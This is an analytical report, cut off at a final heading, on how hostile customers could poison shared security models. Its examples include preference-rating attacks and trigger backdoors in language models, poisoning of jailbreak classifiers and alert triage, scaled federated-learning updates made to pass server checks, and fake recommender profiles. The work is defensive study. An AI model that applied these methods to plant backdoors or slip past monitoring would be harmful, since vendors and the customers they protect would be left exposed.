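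CrowdStrike told reporters that it had dismissed a "suspicious insider" in October 2025 after an investigation found that he had shared pictures of his screen, according to *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers* (Paganini, 2025). The company maintained that its systems were never compromised and that customers remained protected. SecurityWeek noted that it was unclear whether the man was an employee, a contractor or a business partner.

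The hackers gave a fuller account, which CrowdStrike has not confirmed. They said they offered him $25,000 for access to the company's network and received authentication cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in. SecurityWeek reported that they claimed to have paid him, while Paganini mentions only an offer. Paganini and The Stack both reported the hackers' claim that CrowdStrike caught him before they could use the access. The hackers also tried to buy CrowdStrike's reports about two hacking groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they wanted to change what CrowdStrike's products detect.

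An attacker could also try to get hired by a vendor. SentinelOne tracked about 360 fake identities and more than 1,000 job applications that it linked to North Korean IT workers, including some applications to its threat-intelligence team. Its recruiters helped spot many of them, and the company stayed in contact with some suspects to study their methods. SentinelOne describes these as attempts and does not report hiring anyone. The operation also uses front companies to launder money, which suggests that the workers are at least partly after wages.

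Attackers may also try to reach a vendor through its suppliers. SentinelOne found that suspected Chinese hackers had broken into a company that handled equipment for the vendor's employees. SentinelOne then examined its own systems and found no sign that the intruders had reached them, but it could not tell whether they had meant to go further than the supplier.

### Cost, trust and time

The table uses these cases to compare the ways an attacker could gain access. Where the cited sources give no figures, the entries on number and trustworthiness are estimates based on how each kind of access works.

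| Source of access | Reported cost | How many tenants | How trustworthy it looks | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trial | None | Several, apparently, at Elastic | Low, especially with a throwaway email address | 84 minutes at Huntress; at least ten days at Elastic |
| Licence bought by impersonation | Price of a licence, not reported | One for each impersonated company | Moderate to high | Not reported |
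| Stolen customer login | Low if it comes from a collection of stolen passwords | One for each usable login | High, because the customer is real | Not reported |
| Service provider's account | Not reported | Possibly all the tenants the provider manages | High | Not reported |
| Insider at a customer | Offers of more than $20,000 | Usually one | High | Not reported |
| Insider at a vendor | Offer of $25,000 at CrowdStrike | None needed | Highest | Before the hackers could use the access, by their account |

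An attacker with little money would start with free trials, but their value depends on whether the vendor includes trial customers' verdicts in its shared results. SentinelOne, Huntress and Elastic have all found criminals using or seeking access to their products, but the published accounts don't cover whether trial verdicts are shared. A vendor could leave these verdicts out, or give them less weight until the account has a track record. It might be reluctant to do either, because trial customers may expect to see the full product working, including its response to their feedback.

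Even a short trial could be long enough for an attacker to get a say in the pool. An 84-minute account would span at least one of the hourly updates to Microsoft's TITAN, and a ten-day account would span at least one weekly retraining of Guided Response. The 84-minute and ten-day trials were not on Microsoft's service, and Microsoft may exclude such accounts.

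## How much hostile feedback does it take to change a shared language model?

An attacker with an account still has to give enough false feedback to change what other customers see. Some security assistants, including Security Copilot, write their answers with a large language model, an AI system trained on a lot of text. In laboratory experiments, a few hundred false ratings have changed small language models, though the effect depended heavily on the behavior the researchers were trying to produce. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a commercial security assistant.

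AI companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users and periodically retrain their models on them. According to Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), companies have generally treated this as low-risk because a few malicious ratings should have little effect among many honest ones, and users can rate the model's answers but not write them. Their paper, *LLM Hypnosis*, tests whether this is enough protection.

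### How ratings change a model

Training a model on people's ratings is called preference tuning. It makes answers that people liked more likely and answers they disliked less likely. The main method in the experiment, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), adjusts the model to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, across all the rated answers:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

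Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. r measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, as the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. z measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have drifted overall, β is a fixed setting, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose an answer becomes ten times as likely during training, so r is about 2.3. If we ignore z and use the experiment's β of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.44 if the user gave the answer a thumbs-up. It rises to 0.56 if the user gave a thumbs-down, so training makes the answer less likely. The formula has no term for who gave the rating or whether the answer is true.

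### What one user's ratings could do

The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' experiment can write prompts and rate answers but can't edit the training data. The attacker rewards wrong answers that the model would normally give only rarely. The researchers simulated these ratings instead of sending them through a live product, and mixed them with a public collection of ordinary feedback. Most tests used 2,000 ratings, 10% of them hostile. The models, Zephyr-7B-beta and Qwen 2.5-7B, are freely available and have about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

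In one test, the researchers invented an animal called a wag and rewarded the claim that it lives in the African jungle. They then asked the model to choose between a false statement about the wag and a true one. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Random choice would give 50%, so at 51% the model no longer favored the true statement but had not clearly adopted the false claim.

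Attackers needed fewer ratings to make the model favor fake financial news, such as a report that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9%. The model chose the fake version 34% of the time before the attack and 73% after training on 10,000 honest ratings and 100 hostile ones (about 1% of the total). The attacks barely changed the models' scores on a short general-knowledge test, so a vendor that checked only overall ability would probably have missed them.

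The results were much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. When asked what a wag is, it went back to its original answers in every setup of up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% of them were hostile. The fake news also failed to carry over into its written answers at these volumes. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, only 16% of the answers contained the false claims.

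Insecure programming was the exception. After the standard 200 hostile ratings, 60% of the model's open-ended programming answers skipped the check that a website is genuine. Hillel and colleagues suggest that encouraging a model to do something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a fact that contradicts what it knows.

The effect was also weaker under a second training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from people's choices between two answers. With the same share of hostile data, the model chose the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. The researchers call this comparable to KTO, which seems generous given KTO's earlier 51% to 65%.

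*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports similarly uneven results from a later DPO experiment. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another. Both models had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this only partly affected the text they generated.

### Earlier attacks on human feedback

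Earlier studies usually gave the attacker more control. Hillel and colleagues note that they typically let the attacker control both the question and the answer. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes two such studies. In RankPoison, a hostile annotator swapped preference labels so that the model learned to write longer answers. In PoisonBench, a set of tests across many models, even small amounts of poisoned preference data could affect behaviour.

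An attacker who can only reverse the labels in an existing set of preferences has less control. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies this case and notes that the effect on the model is less direct and harder to predict. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the family of methods that includes preference tuning.) A customer who grades whatever alerts arrive has about this much control. The criminal group that runs its own password-stealing program and then grades the alerts has more, because it also chooses what there is to grade.

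### Does the number of hostile examples matter, or their share?

Adding honest customers makes a vendor's pool safer if an attack's success depends on the share of feedback that is hostile. If it depends on the number of hostile verdicts instead, adding honest customers doesn't help, and an attacker who could contaminate a small vendor's model could contaminate a large one's with the same effort.

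Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents taught the model to write gibberish after a particular phrase. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor.

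The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, including one of OpenAI's. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Hillel and colleagues' fake-news test supports the same conclusion.

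However, the backdoors in these experiments were simple, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the one backdoor that the researchers tested this way. They did not test whether a backdoor would survive the safety training that companies normally do before release. The attacker could also write the poisoned text, which a user giving ratings can't do.

Later research supports both views. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, but its more complicated backdoor needed at least 750. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gave models a hidden bias in favour of a chosen subject and found that the poisoned examples' share of the training data mattered.

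Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make poisoning stronger. In one experiment, they added a white patch to each of 500 images of handwritten digits and labelled them all as sevens. A small image classifier trained on these and some ordinary digits mistook other patched digits for sevens 9.8% of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the same digits without patches, that rate rose to 60.5%.

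Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the label "seven" depends on the patch or the digits. The clean images show that such digits aren't labelled "seven" without the patch, so the label must depend on the patch. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in language models, although clean data on unrelated tasks weakened it and a minimum number of poisoned examples was still needed. A vendor that tested a suspicious customer's verdicts by training a model on them alone might therefore wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

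| Study | What the attacker supplied | What mattered most | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | Ratings of the model's own answers | Number | 100 hostile ratings were effective among 10,000 honest ones |
| Souly and colleagues | Text for training | Number | 250 documents worked at every model size; 100 failed |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Complete training examples | Number, above a threshold | 750 was the minimum, even when poisoned examples were about half the data |
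| Draganov and colleagues | Complete training examples | Share | 2,000 in 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000 |
| Clarke and colleagues | Complete training examples | Number, share and similarity of the clean data | Similar clean data strengthened the effect; unrelated data weakened it |

These results may conflict less than they seem to, because honest data may dilute hostile data mainly when both concern the same thing. The honest ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiment had nothing to do with the S&P 500, so they did little to contradict the false claim. Most of the clean text in Souly and colleagues' experiment was also unrelated to the trigger phrase. Draganov and colleagues, however, were trying to instill a general attitude, and their clean examples showed the same kinds of answers without that attitude.

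If so, the remote-control program that the engineering firm's contractor used would be fairly safe from contamination, because thousands of customers may have graded alerts about it. A new program that only the criminal group has graded wouldn't have that protection, no matter how large the pool was.

### Experiments on security models

The 2026 experiment closest to a shared detection service is in *Rapid Poison*, where Huang, Chang and colleagues studied a way to keep jailbreak classifiers up to date. When a new jailbreak gets past the classifier, a language model writes variations on it, and the vendor retrains the classifier on those variations. According to the paper, Anthropic uses this approach in its safeguards.

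The attackers could submit jailbreaks but couldn't change labels or harmless examples. They needed to poison only 1% of 6,000 training examples. This took 18 submissions because the software turned each one into about three examples. One attack made the classifier block 95% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned its rivals Claude and Gemini. Another attack made the classifier miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained a feature the attackers had chosen.

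An attacker could easily make 18 submissions from one account, but the researchers tested a reconstruction built on Meta's Llama Guard 4, not a working commercial system. The attack also relied on manipulating the language model that writes the variations, so it wouldn't work the same way on a vendor that trains directly on its customers' submissions.

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* reports an experiment closer to alert triage. The experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on 1,000 synthetic alerts plus about 100 malicious alerts, mislabelled as benign, from a user called Alice. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test. When trained only on clean data, Llama dismissed 20% of these alerts and Qwen 71%, so the poisoned data changed Llama far more.

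The poison also lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary alerts to 82.7%, compared with 96% when trained on clean data. A vendor with a clean model for comparison would probably notice the drop, but the security team in the scenario might not, because it was replacing an untrained version that scored 18%.

Changes in training can cause large errors even without an attacker. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to triage alerts in a simulated company. After training on labelled alerts, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from types of attack it had not seen. Further training with automatic rewards for correct answers raised this error rate to between 43% and 86% across six attempts, while a second round of the original training reduced it to 13%. A vendor that saw its model start closing more real alerts would have to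 rule out its own training choices before suspecting a customer.

### What carries over to a security assistant

The weak results for open-ended answers may be less reassuring for triage than for chatbots. A triage model chooses from two or three grades, which is more like answering a multiple-choice question than writing an open-ended answer. If the vendor trains directly on customers' grades, the customer also supplies the answer the model learns to give, rather than only approving one the model wrote. Hillel and colleagues tested a similar level of control by putting false answers directly into the training data. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated the claim in 93% of open-ended answers.

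But a triage model has evidence that Hillel and colleagues' model lacked. Their model would have learned little about wags in training, whereas a new password-stealing program may behave like hundreds of others that honest customers have graded as threats. False grades for the new program would have to outweigh the evidence from those similar programs.

Rare alerts would probably be the easiest target, as with Guided Response's triage model. A hundred false grades would make up less than 0.03% of the 388,336 detections used to train CrowdStrike's model, but they could be most or all of the grades for a new program. That would favor the attacker whether the effect depended on the number of false grades or their share. To get those grades into the data, however, the attacker would probably have to fool CrowdStrike's own analysts repeatedly.

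Whether 100 grades from one customer would stand out depends on the service. The ten organisations that graded Microsoft's threat-detection agent most often gave about 25 grades each in 120 days, so a customer who gave 100 would stand out. The same customer would not stand out in a region where Guided Response has 139,000 graded incidents in two weeks.

Vendors could review feedback before training on it, but automated review may discard the most valuable feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve faulty answers from real conversations. A large model fixed 89% of the problems when it could see the user's feedback and 70% when it could not. In cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, a second language model, acting as judge, preferred that version 34% to 54% of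 the time. These figures are rough because human reviewers often disagreed with the automated check of whether a problem was fixed.

A vendor that let a language model throw out feedback it disagreed with would therefore lose many honest corrections along with the false ones. A better option for files is to run them in a sandbox and compare their behaviour with the customer's verdict, but this wouldn't help with the contractor's visit.

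Vendors could also look for suspicious patterns in the feedback. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests tracking how fast feedback arrives, how much authority its source has, and whether ratings suddenly shift, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings from one region. A hundred false grades spread over several months would probably not cause such a jump. The paper doesn't test its suggestions.

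Outsiders also don't know how much of the feedback reaches training. The "model adjustments" that Microsoft makes in response to Security Copilot ratings may not involve training, and the experiments on preference tuning would then be weak evidence about the risk. If Microsoft does train on the ratings, it could measure the risk by adding 100 false ratings about one rare kind of alert to a copy of its training data and checking whether the retrained model gives different advice.

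## Does combining many customers' model updates dilute a hostile one?

Customers can help train a shared model without handing over their data. In federated learning, each customer trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes. If the vendor averages changes from thousands of customers, a hostile customer who follows the procedure but trains on bad data should usually have little effect. However, a customer who tampers with the changes can outweigh everyone else unless the vendor limits the size of each customer's changes.

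### How the averaging works

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google for phones, whose data is often private or too large to upload. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some or all of the participants. Each one trains its copy on its own data, subtracts the old model from the new one and sends back the difference, called an update. The server combines the updates and starts the next round. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the combining step like this:

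new model = old model + (η ÷ n) × (sum of the updates)

Here n is the total number of participants and η controls how far the model moves in each round. If ten participants all take part and η is 1, the server adds the plain average of their updates to the model.

Suppose ten companies train a malware detector this way. One number in the model controls how strongly reading saved passwords counts as a sign of malware. Nine honest companies send updates between 0.8 and 1.2 for that number, which add up to 9. The tenth company is a front for the criminal group with the password-stealing program, and it sends −19. The sum is −10 and the average is −1, so the number falls by as much as the honest companies wanted to raise it.

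### Replacing the model in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the same trick on whole models. Their attacker fully controls one or a few participants, including the software that produces the updates. The attacker trains a model that does its normal job but also contains a backdoor, then multiplies the difference between that model and the current one by n ÷ η. The server's formula cancels that factor, so the new shared model is almost identical to the backdoored one. The attack works best late in training, when the honest updates largely cancel one another.

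In one experiment, 100 participants trained an image classifier, ten per round, and the attacker wanted it to mistake cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, for birds. In another, a word predictor was trained on posts from about 83,000 Reddit users, 100 per round, and the attacker wanted to choose the word it predicted at the end of particular sentences. One hostile update in one round raised the success rate of this planted behavior, or backdoor, to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded as honest participants continued training. It tended to last longer if their data contained little that resembled the trigger, as would be the case for a new program that few customers had encountered.

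Poisoning data without enlarging the resulting update was much less effective. Averaging cancelled most of the update, and the single-round attack failed. In the image test, an attacker who enlarged the update did as well with 1% of the participants as a data poisoner did with 20%. In the word test, the same method needed eight of about 80,000 participants for an average success rate of 50%. The paper gives the number a data poisoner would need as 400 in one place and 2.5% of participants (about 2,000) in another, but even 400 is 50 times as many.

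A server could look for suspicious updates, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained hostile updates to resemble normal ones. In some systems the server can't inspect individual updates, because they use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that shows the server only the combined result. This protects each participant's privacy but also hides who sent the hostile update.

### Defences that also silence an honest outlier

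The simplest defence, norm-bounding, shrinks any update above a fixed size. Other defences replace the average. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each number in the model, while the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes both methods as simple and fast, but better suited to models with few parameters. Krum compares whole updates and keeps only the one closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates.

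These methods would work well against the criminal group's −19. But suppose the hospital is the first of the ten companies to meet a new kind of attack. The hospital sends an update of 6 for the number in the model that would help recognise the attack, and the other nine send 0.

| Method | Result with the hostile −19 (honest companies want about 1) | Result with the hospital's 6 (the others send 0) |
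|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Norm-bounding, with a limit of 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.98 | 0 |
| Krum | About 1.0 | 0 |

The three methods that best resist the criminal group also discard the hospital's warning. Norm-bounding lets through weakened versions of both the hostile update and the warning. None of the methods can distinguish the two cases using the numbers alone, because in both a single company disagrees with nine others.

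Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured a similar loss of accuracy without any attacker present. Their word predictor's accuracy was 19.3% with averaging and 16.2% with a median. Krum made their attack easier, because honest updates were so scattered that a hostile one placed near the current model often had the closest neighbours. Norm-bounding combined with random noise worked better, but the backdoor still succeeded for some sentences when the attacker controlled 5% of the participants in a round. Settings strict enough to stop it made the model noticeably worse at its main task.

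There is also a mathematical limit to what extra participants can do. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that, leaving out constants and minor factors, the trimmed mean's error is about

a ÷ √d + 1 ÷ √(d × p)

where a is the hostile share of participants, d is the number of records each one has and p is the number of participants. Adding participants shrinks only the second part. If a tenth of them are hostile, the first part is as large in a pool of 10,000 as in a pool of ten. A larger pool therefore helps if the attacker has a fixed number of accounts, but not if the attacker can add accounts as fast as the pool grows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that such results assume that everyone's data follow the same pattern, which would rarely be true of companies with different software and different enemies.

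### Are real systems harder to poison?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that research had exaggerated the danger by assuming attackers control far too many participants. Some attacks assumed control of up to 25%, which would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard with about a billion installations. They considered 0.1% a realistic maximum for attackers who can only feed bad data to a device, and 0.01% for those who can break into it and rewrite its updates.

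The simulations had between 1,000 and 34,000 participants. With plain averaging, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of participants had bad data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% rewrote their updates. Rewritten updates from 0.01% of participants lowered the accuracy of a model trained on shopping records from 85.4% to 76.4%. The paper's figures for a third test, on handwriting, are inconsistent. With norm-bounding, a trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, even when 1% of participants were hostile. Limiting how much data each participant could contribute was also highly effective against bad data.

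These results contradict the earlier ones less directly than they seem to. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that lower overall accuracy, whereas a backdoor leaves it unchanged. They note in an appendix that simply mislabelling data can insert a backdoor despite strong defences, although this doesn't affect overall accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' eight participants out of 80,000 are also only 0.01% of the total, which is within the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic.

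For phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues still have a strong case once the server limits the size of updates. The backdoor then needed about 50 hostile participants in a round of 1,000, while an attacker who controlled 0.01% of all phones would have, on average, one participant every ten rounds. But they assume that the operator keeps fake accounts out. One intruder apparently opened trials at Elastic, which suggests that a security vendor can't rely on that assumption.

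### Ten organisations instead of a billion phones

Companies that train a detector together would be a much smaller group. Shejwalkar and colleagues say such groups usually have at most about 100 organisations, all of which take part in every round. In their test with 50 organisations, bad data from a small share of the organisations' own users had no effect. They did not test an organisation that rewrites its model updates, because they considered this impractical among companies with contracts and professionally maintained software. A contract would be less of an obstacle to a group like Nitrogen, which reportedly buys security licences in other companies' names.

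With ten organisations, one hostile organisation makes up 10% of every round, twice the share that got past norm-bounding in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' test. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) notes that many defences assume an honest majority in each round. A criminal group could break that assumption by running six Sybil accounts alongside five real customers.

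Defences vary widely in effectiveness at this scale. *Defending the Edge* (2025) simulated ten organisations and reported that its own defence, FeRA, kept the backdoor's success rate below 2%. The rate was above 60% with FoolsGold, an older method that treats very similar updates as a sign of Sybil accounts.

The closest test to a shared security service is in *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), where Tusar and Sazid trained an intrusion detector across ten simulated participants with different network traffic. Hostile participants taught the detector to label attacks as harmless if certain traffic measurements were raised by a fixed amount. The table shows how often this worked with plain averaging and with two defences that use a small set of trusted data on the server. FLTrust favours updates that point in the same direction as one trained on the trusted data. RepGuard, Tusar and Sazid's own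 method, favours models that respond similarly to the trusted data.

| Hostile participants out of ten | Plain averaging | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 67% | 49% |
| 2 | 94% | 98% | 68% |
| 3 | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 99% | 100% | 64% |

These are averages of six runs that often differed widely, so small gaps mean little. The size of the change to the traffic mattered more than the choice of defence. When Tusar and Sazid halved the change, the backdoor worked 40% of the time with plain averaging and 10% with RepGuard. When they at least doubled it, the backdoor almost always worked, regardless of the defence. On one of their other two datasets, though, the defences cut even a strong backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to between 40% and 59%.

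They also tried telling the server exactly which change to look for, which reduced the attack's success rate from 49% to 12%. A vendor would rarely know this in advance, and Tusar and Sazid argue that some earlier defences looked better than they were because their tests assumed the server knew it.

RepGuard also drops updates from honest participants. If the server expects up to two hostile participants out of ten, it keeps six updates and drops four, at least two of which must be honest. The first company to meet a new attack would be a likely candidate to be dropped. Tusar and Sazid rebuilt another defence, P4P, from its published description, and their version did slightly worse than plain averaging on the main dataset. They suspect this was partly because it also excluded honest participants with unusual data. They don't attribute the result to the original P4P, whose code is not public.

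Unusual data is also a large part of why customers cooperate. *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators* (Röder, Babu and Schleif, 2026) simulates ten organisations that each see only fragments of several attack campaigns. The server compares the organisations' updates because victims of the same campaign should send similar ones. FoolsGold would treat that similarity as a sign of Sybil accounts, so it might penalise companies hit by the same campaign. The comparison also requires the server to see individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation.

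Röder and colleagues weight each update by how much data the organisation has. If the server relied on organisations to report this honestly, a hostile one could overstate how much data it has and gain influence without enlarging its update.

Some designs make participants depend on one another even more. *Role-Aware Multi-modal federated learning system for detecting phishing webpages* (Wang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) combines detectors for web addresses, page code and images, and reports 97.5% accuracy on one dataset. A company with no images of its own can use the image detector that others trained, but it would have no image data with which to notice a problem. Searches of research papers found no comparable test of hostile participants in malware detection shared between organisations.

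### Vendors that collect verdicts directly

Shejwalkar and colleagues name three companies that use federated learning: Google for Gboard, Apple for Siri, and WeBank for credit-risk predictions. None of these uses is a security product. In Guided Response and WildFire, by contrast, customers' grades or files go to the vendor, which does the training or analysis itself.

The most powerful attack on federated learning would not work on services that pool customers' verdicts, because an analyst can grade an alert as a false positive but can't make that grade count a hundred times as much as anyone else's. A hostile customer would have to submit a hundred grades, which a per-customer limit could prevent. The vendor can also examine the alerts and files behind the grades, while a federated server receives only a list of numbers from each customer or, with secure aggregation, only the total across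 customers.

The findings that plain data poisoning works poorly are therefore more relevant. But they depend on many honest participants counteracting the poisoned updates, and a new program that few customers have graded would not have that many.

The hospital's problem also applies to pooled verdicts. A vendor that discounts verdicts for disagreeing with the majority would discount the first customer to report a new threat, when that customer's verdict is most useful to everyone else.

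## What do fake-rating attacks on recommender systems show about shared verdicts?

A vendor could rely most on customers whose past verdicts resemble those of the customer it is advising, instead of discounting customers who disagree with the majority. Film sites and online shops have used this method, called collaborative filtering, to make recommendations since the 1990s. It assumes that if two people have agreed before, one's opinion of a new film is a good guide to the other's. A security service that showed the hospital how similar customers had judged an alert would make the same assumption.

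Researchers have studied the effects of fake ratings on recommender systems for more than twenty years, and there is no comparable body of research on security assistants. SentinelOne's Community Verdict may only loosely resemble a recommender system, though, because it compares alerts and the company has not said whether it also compares customers.

### How a few fake profiles change a prediction

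Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested a widely used formula:

predicted rating = user's average + sum of [similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average)] ÷ sum of similarities

The neighbours are the 20 most similar users who have rated the item. Similarity is a correlation, which is close to 1 if two users' ratings rise and fall together. Subtracting each neighbour's average rating adjusts for people who rate everything highly.

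Suppose security customers rated alerts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous), and each customer's average rating was 3. The hospital receives an alert about the criminal group's password-stealing program. Three honest customers have already rated it. The group then adds three fake customers, which have high similarity scores with the hospital because they rated well-known threats correctly.

| Customer | Similarity to the hospital | Rating of the program |
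|---|---|---|
| Honest customer A | 0.8 | 5 |
| Honest customer B | 0.6 | 5 |
| Honest customer C | 0.6 | 4 |
| Three fake customers | 0.9 each | 1 each |

With only the honest customers, the prediction is 3 + 3.4 ÷ 2.0, or 4.7. The fake customers lower it to 3 − 2.0 ÷ 4.7, or about 2.6. If the system used only the three closest customers, all three would be fake and the prediction would be 1.

*Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, by Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, gives an example of a fake-rating attack on a bookshop. The shop predicts that a reader, Alice, would rate a certain book 2 out of 5. An attacker who wants to sell the book adds three fake readers, one of whom agrees perfectly with Alice's past ratings, and the prediction rises to 5.

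### How much the experiments moved ratings

Lam and Riedl used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 people on the website MovieLens. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, known as shills, and chose 22 target films. The shills gave each target either the highest rating, to promote it, or the lowest, to demote it. In the stronger version of the attack, the shills rated every other film close to its average rating, so that they resembled as many real users as possible.

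The table shows how that version affected the targets' predicted ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5. The user-based method is the formula above. The item-based method predicts Alice's rating from her ratings of similar films. Two films count as similar if other people tend to rate them alike.

| Method | Fake users, as a share of real ones | Change when promoting | Change when demoting |
|---|---|---|---|
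| User-based | 25 (0.3%) | +1.03 | −0.66 |
| User-based | 100 (1.3%) | +1.30 | −0.96 |
| Item-based | 25 (0.3%) | +0.36 | −0.33 |
| Item-based | 100 (1.3%) | +0.47 | −0.36 |

Fake ratings were better at promoting items than demoting them, especially with the user-based method. Lam and Riedl suggest this may be because the average rating, 3.6, was already above the middle of the scale. In security, it may be easier to push verdicts towards "harmless", because customers in Microsoft's 12 sampled regions had given 81% of incidents one of the two harmless grades.

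The effect on recommendations was larger than one would expect from these numbers. MovieLens users typically looked at about 40 films in a list. With the user-based method, each user's top 40 included an average of 0.57 target films before the attack and about 11 after 100 shills had promoted those films. With the item-based method, the average stayed below one.

Films with few ratings were the easiest to push into these lists under the user-based method, probably because shills faced less competition for the formula's 20 neighbour places. If only eight real people have rated a film, they can fill at most eight of those places, and shills can take the rest. Lam and Riedl point out that new films have few ratings and are also the ones sellers most want to promote. They recommend that sites seed new items with ratings from trusted people, such as critics. A security vendor could similarly have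 its own analysts judge a new program before it counts any customer's verdict.

The item-based method is also vulnerable. In tests on a smaller MovieLens collection, Williams and colleagues added about ten fake profiles, equal to 1% of users. These profiles gave top marks to the target film and popular horror films, and the lowest mark to everything else. The item-based prediction for horror fans rose by about 0.6 points, though the average effect across all users was unremarkable. In *Toward trustworthy recommender systems*, Mobasher and colleagues (2007) concluded that both methods are highly vulnerable to specific attacks and that hybrid methods may be more robust.

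A criminal group that wanted to attack hospitals could likewise try to resemble hospitals. It would gain little influence over banks, but it may not need any. The blog post *Attacking recommender systems* (2008) argues that this limited reach makes recommenders less attractive to spammers than lists of the most popular items, which everyone sees. A vendor that gives all its customers the same pooled verdict is more like one of those lists.

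Fake raters affect an item-based recommender by changing which films it treats as similar, without altering a user's own ratings. A contaminated triage model could likewise change which incidents Guided Response finds when it searches for similar ones, because that search relies partly on the model's suggested grades.

Lam and Riedl also cite an experiment in which users who saw a manipulated prediction moved their own ratings towards it. This supports the worry that an analyst who sees that other customers dismissed an alert will dismiss it too. The users were rating films, though, and an analyst has more reason than a film fan to check.

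### Detecting fake profiles

An operator who monitored only overall accuracy might not notice the shills. In Lam and Riedl's tests, the average prediction error never rose by more than 0.023 points. They called the evidence inconclusive, because researchers sometimes treat differences of that size as significant.

Looking at individual profiles worked much better. Williams and colleagues trained a classifier on two features of a profile: how far its ratings strayed from other people's, especially for rarely rated films, and the gap between its top ratings and the rest. In a test with 943 real users and nine fake profiles, the classifier caught all nine and wrongly flagged fewer than one real user on average. But the fake profiles in the test used the same type of attack as those in the training data, aimed at different films.

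Attackers who know what a detector looks for can change their profiles to avoid detection. One successful detector relied on shill profiles being very similar, so Cheng and Hurley (2009) studied more varied profiles in *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), attacks that followed a fixed recipe became easy to detect once defenders understood the recipe, so researchers moved on to attacks that adapt to the system.

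Newer recommenders may be more vulnerable to fake profiles. Mu, Liu and colleagues report in *Trust-GRS* that this is true of systems based on graph neural networks, which learn about each user or item partly from its neighbours. Microsoft's TITAN also passes scores between neighbours in a graph, although by simpler averaging.

O'Donovan and Smyth (2006) found in *Is Trust Robust?* that defending a recommender system by giving more weight to trusted users could either reduce or increase the shift in predicted ratings that an attack caused. A fake user can become both trusted and similar to real users by being right about easy cases.

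### Rigging a chatbot ranking

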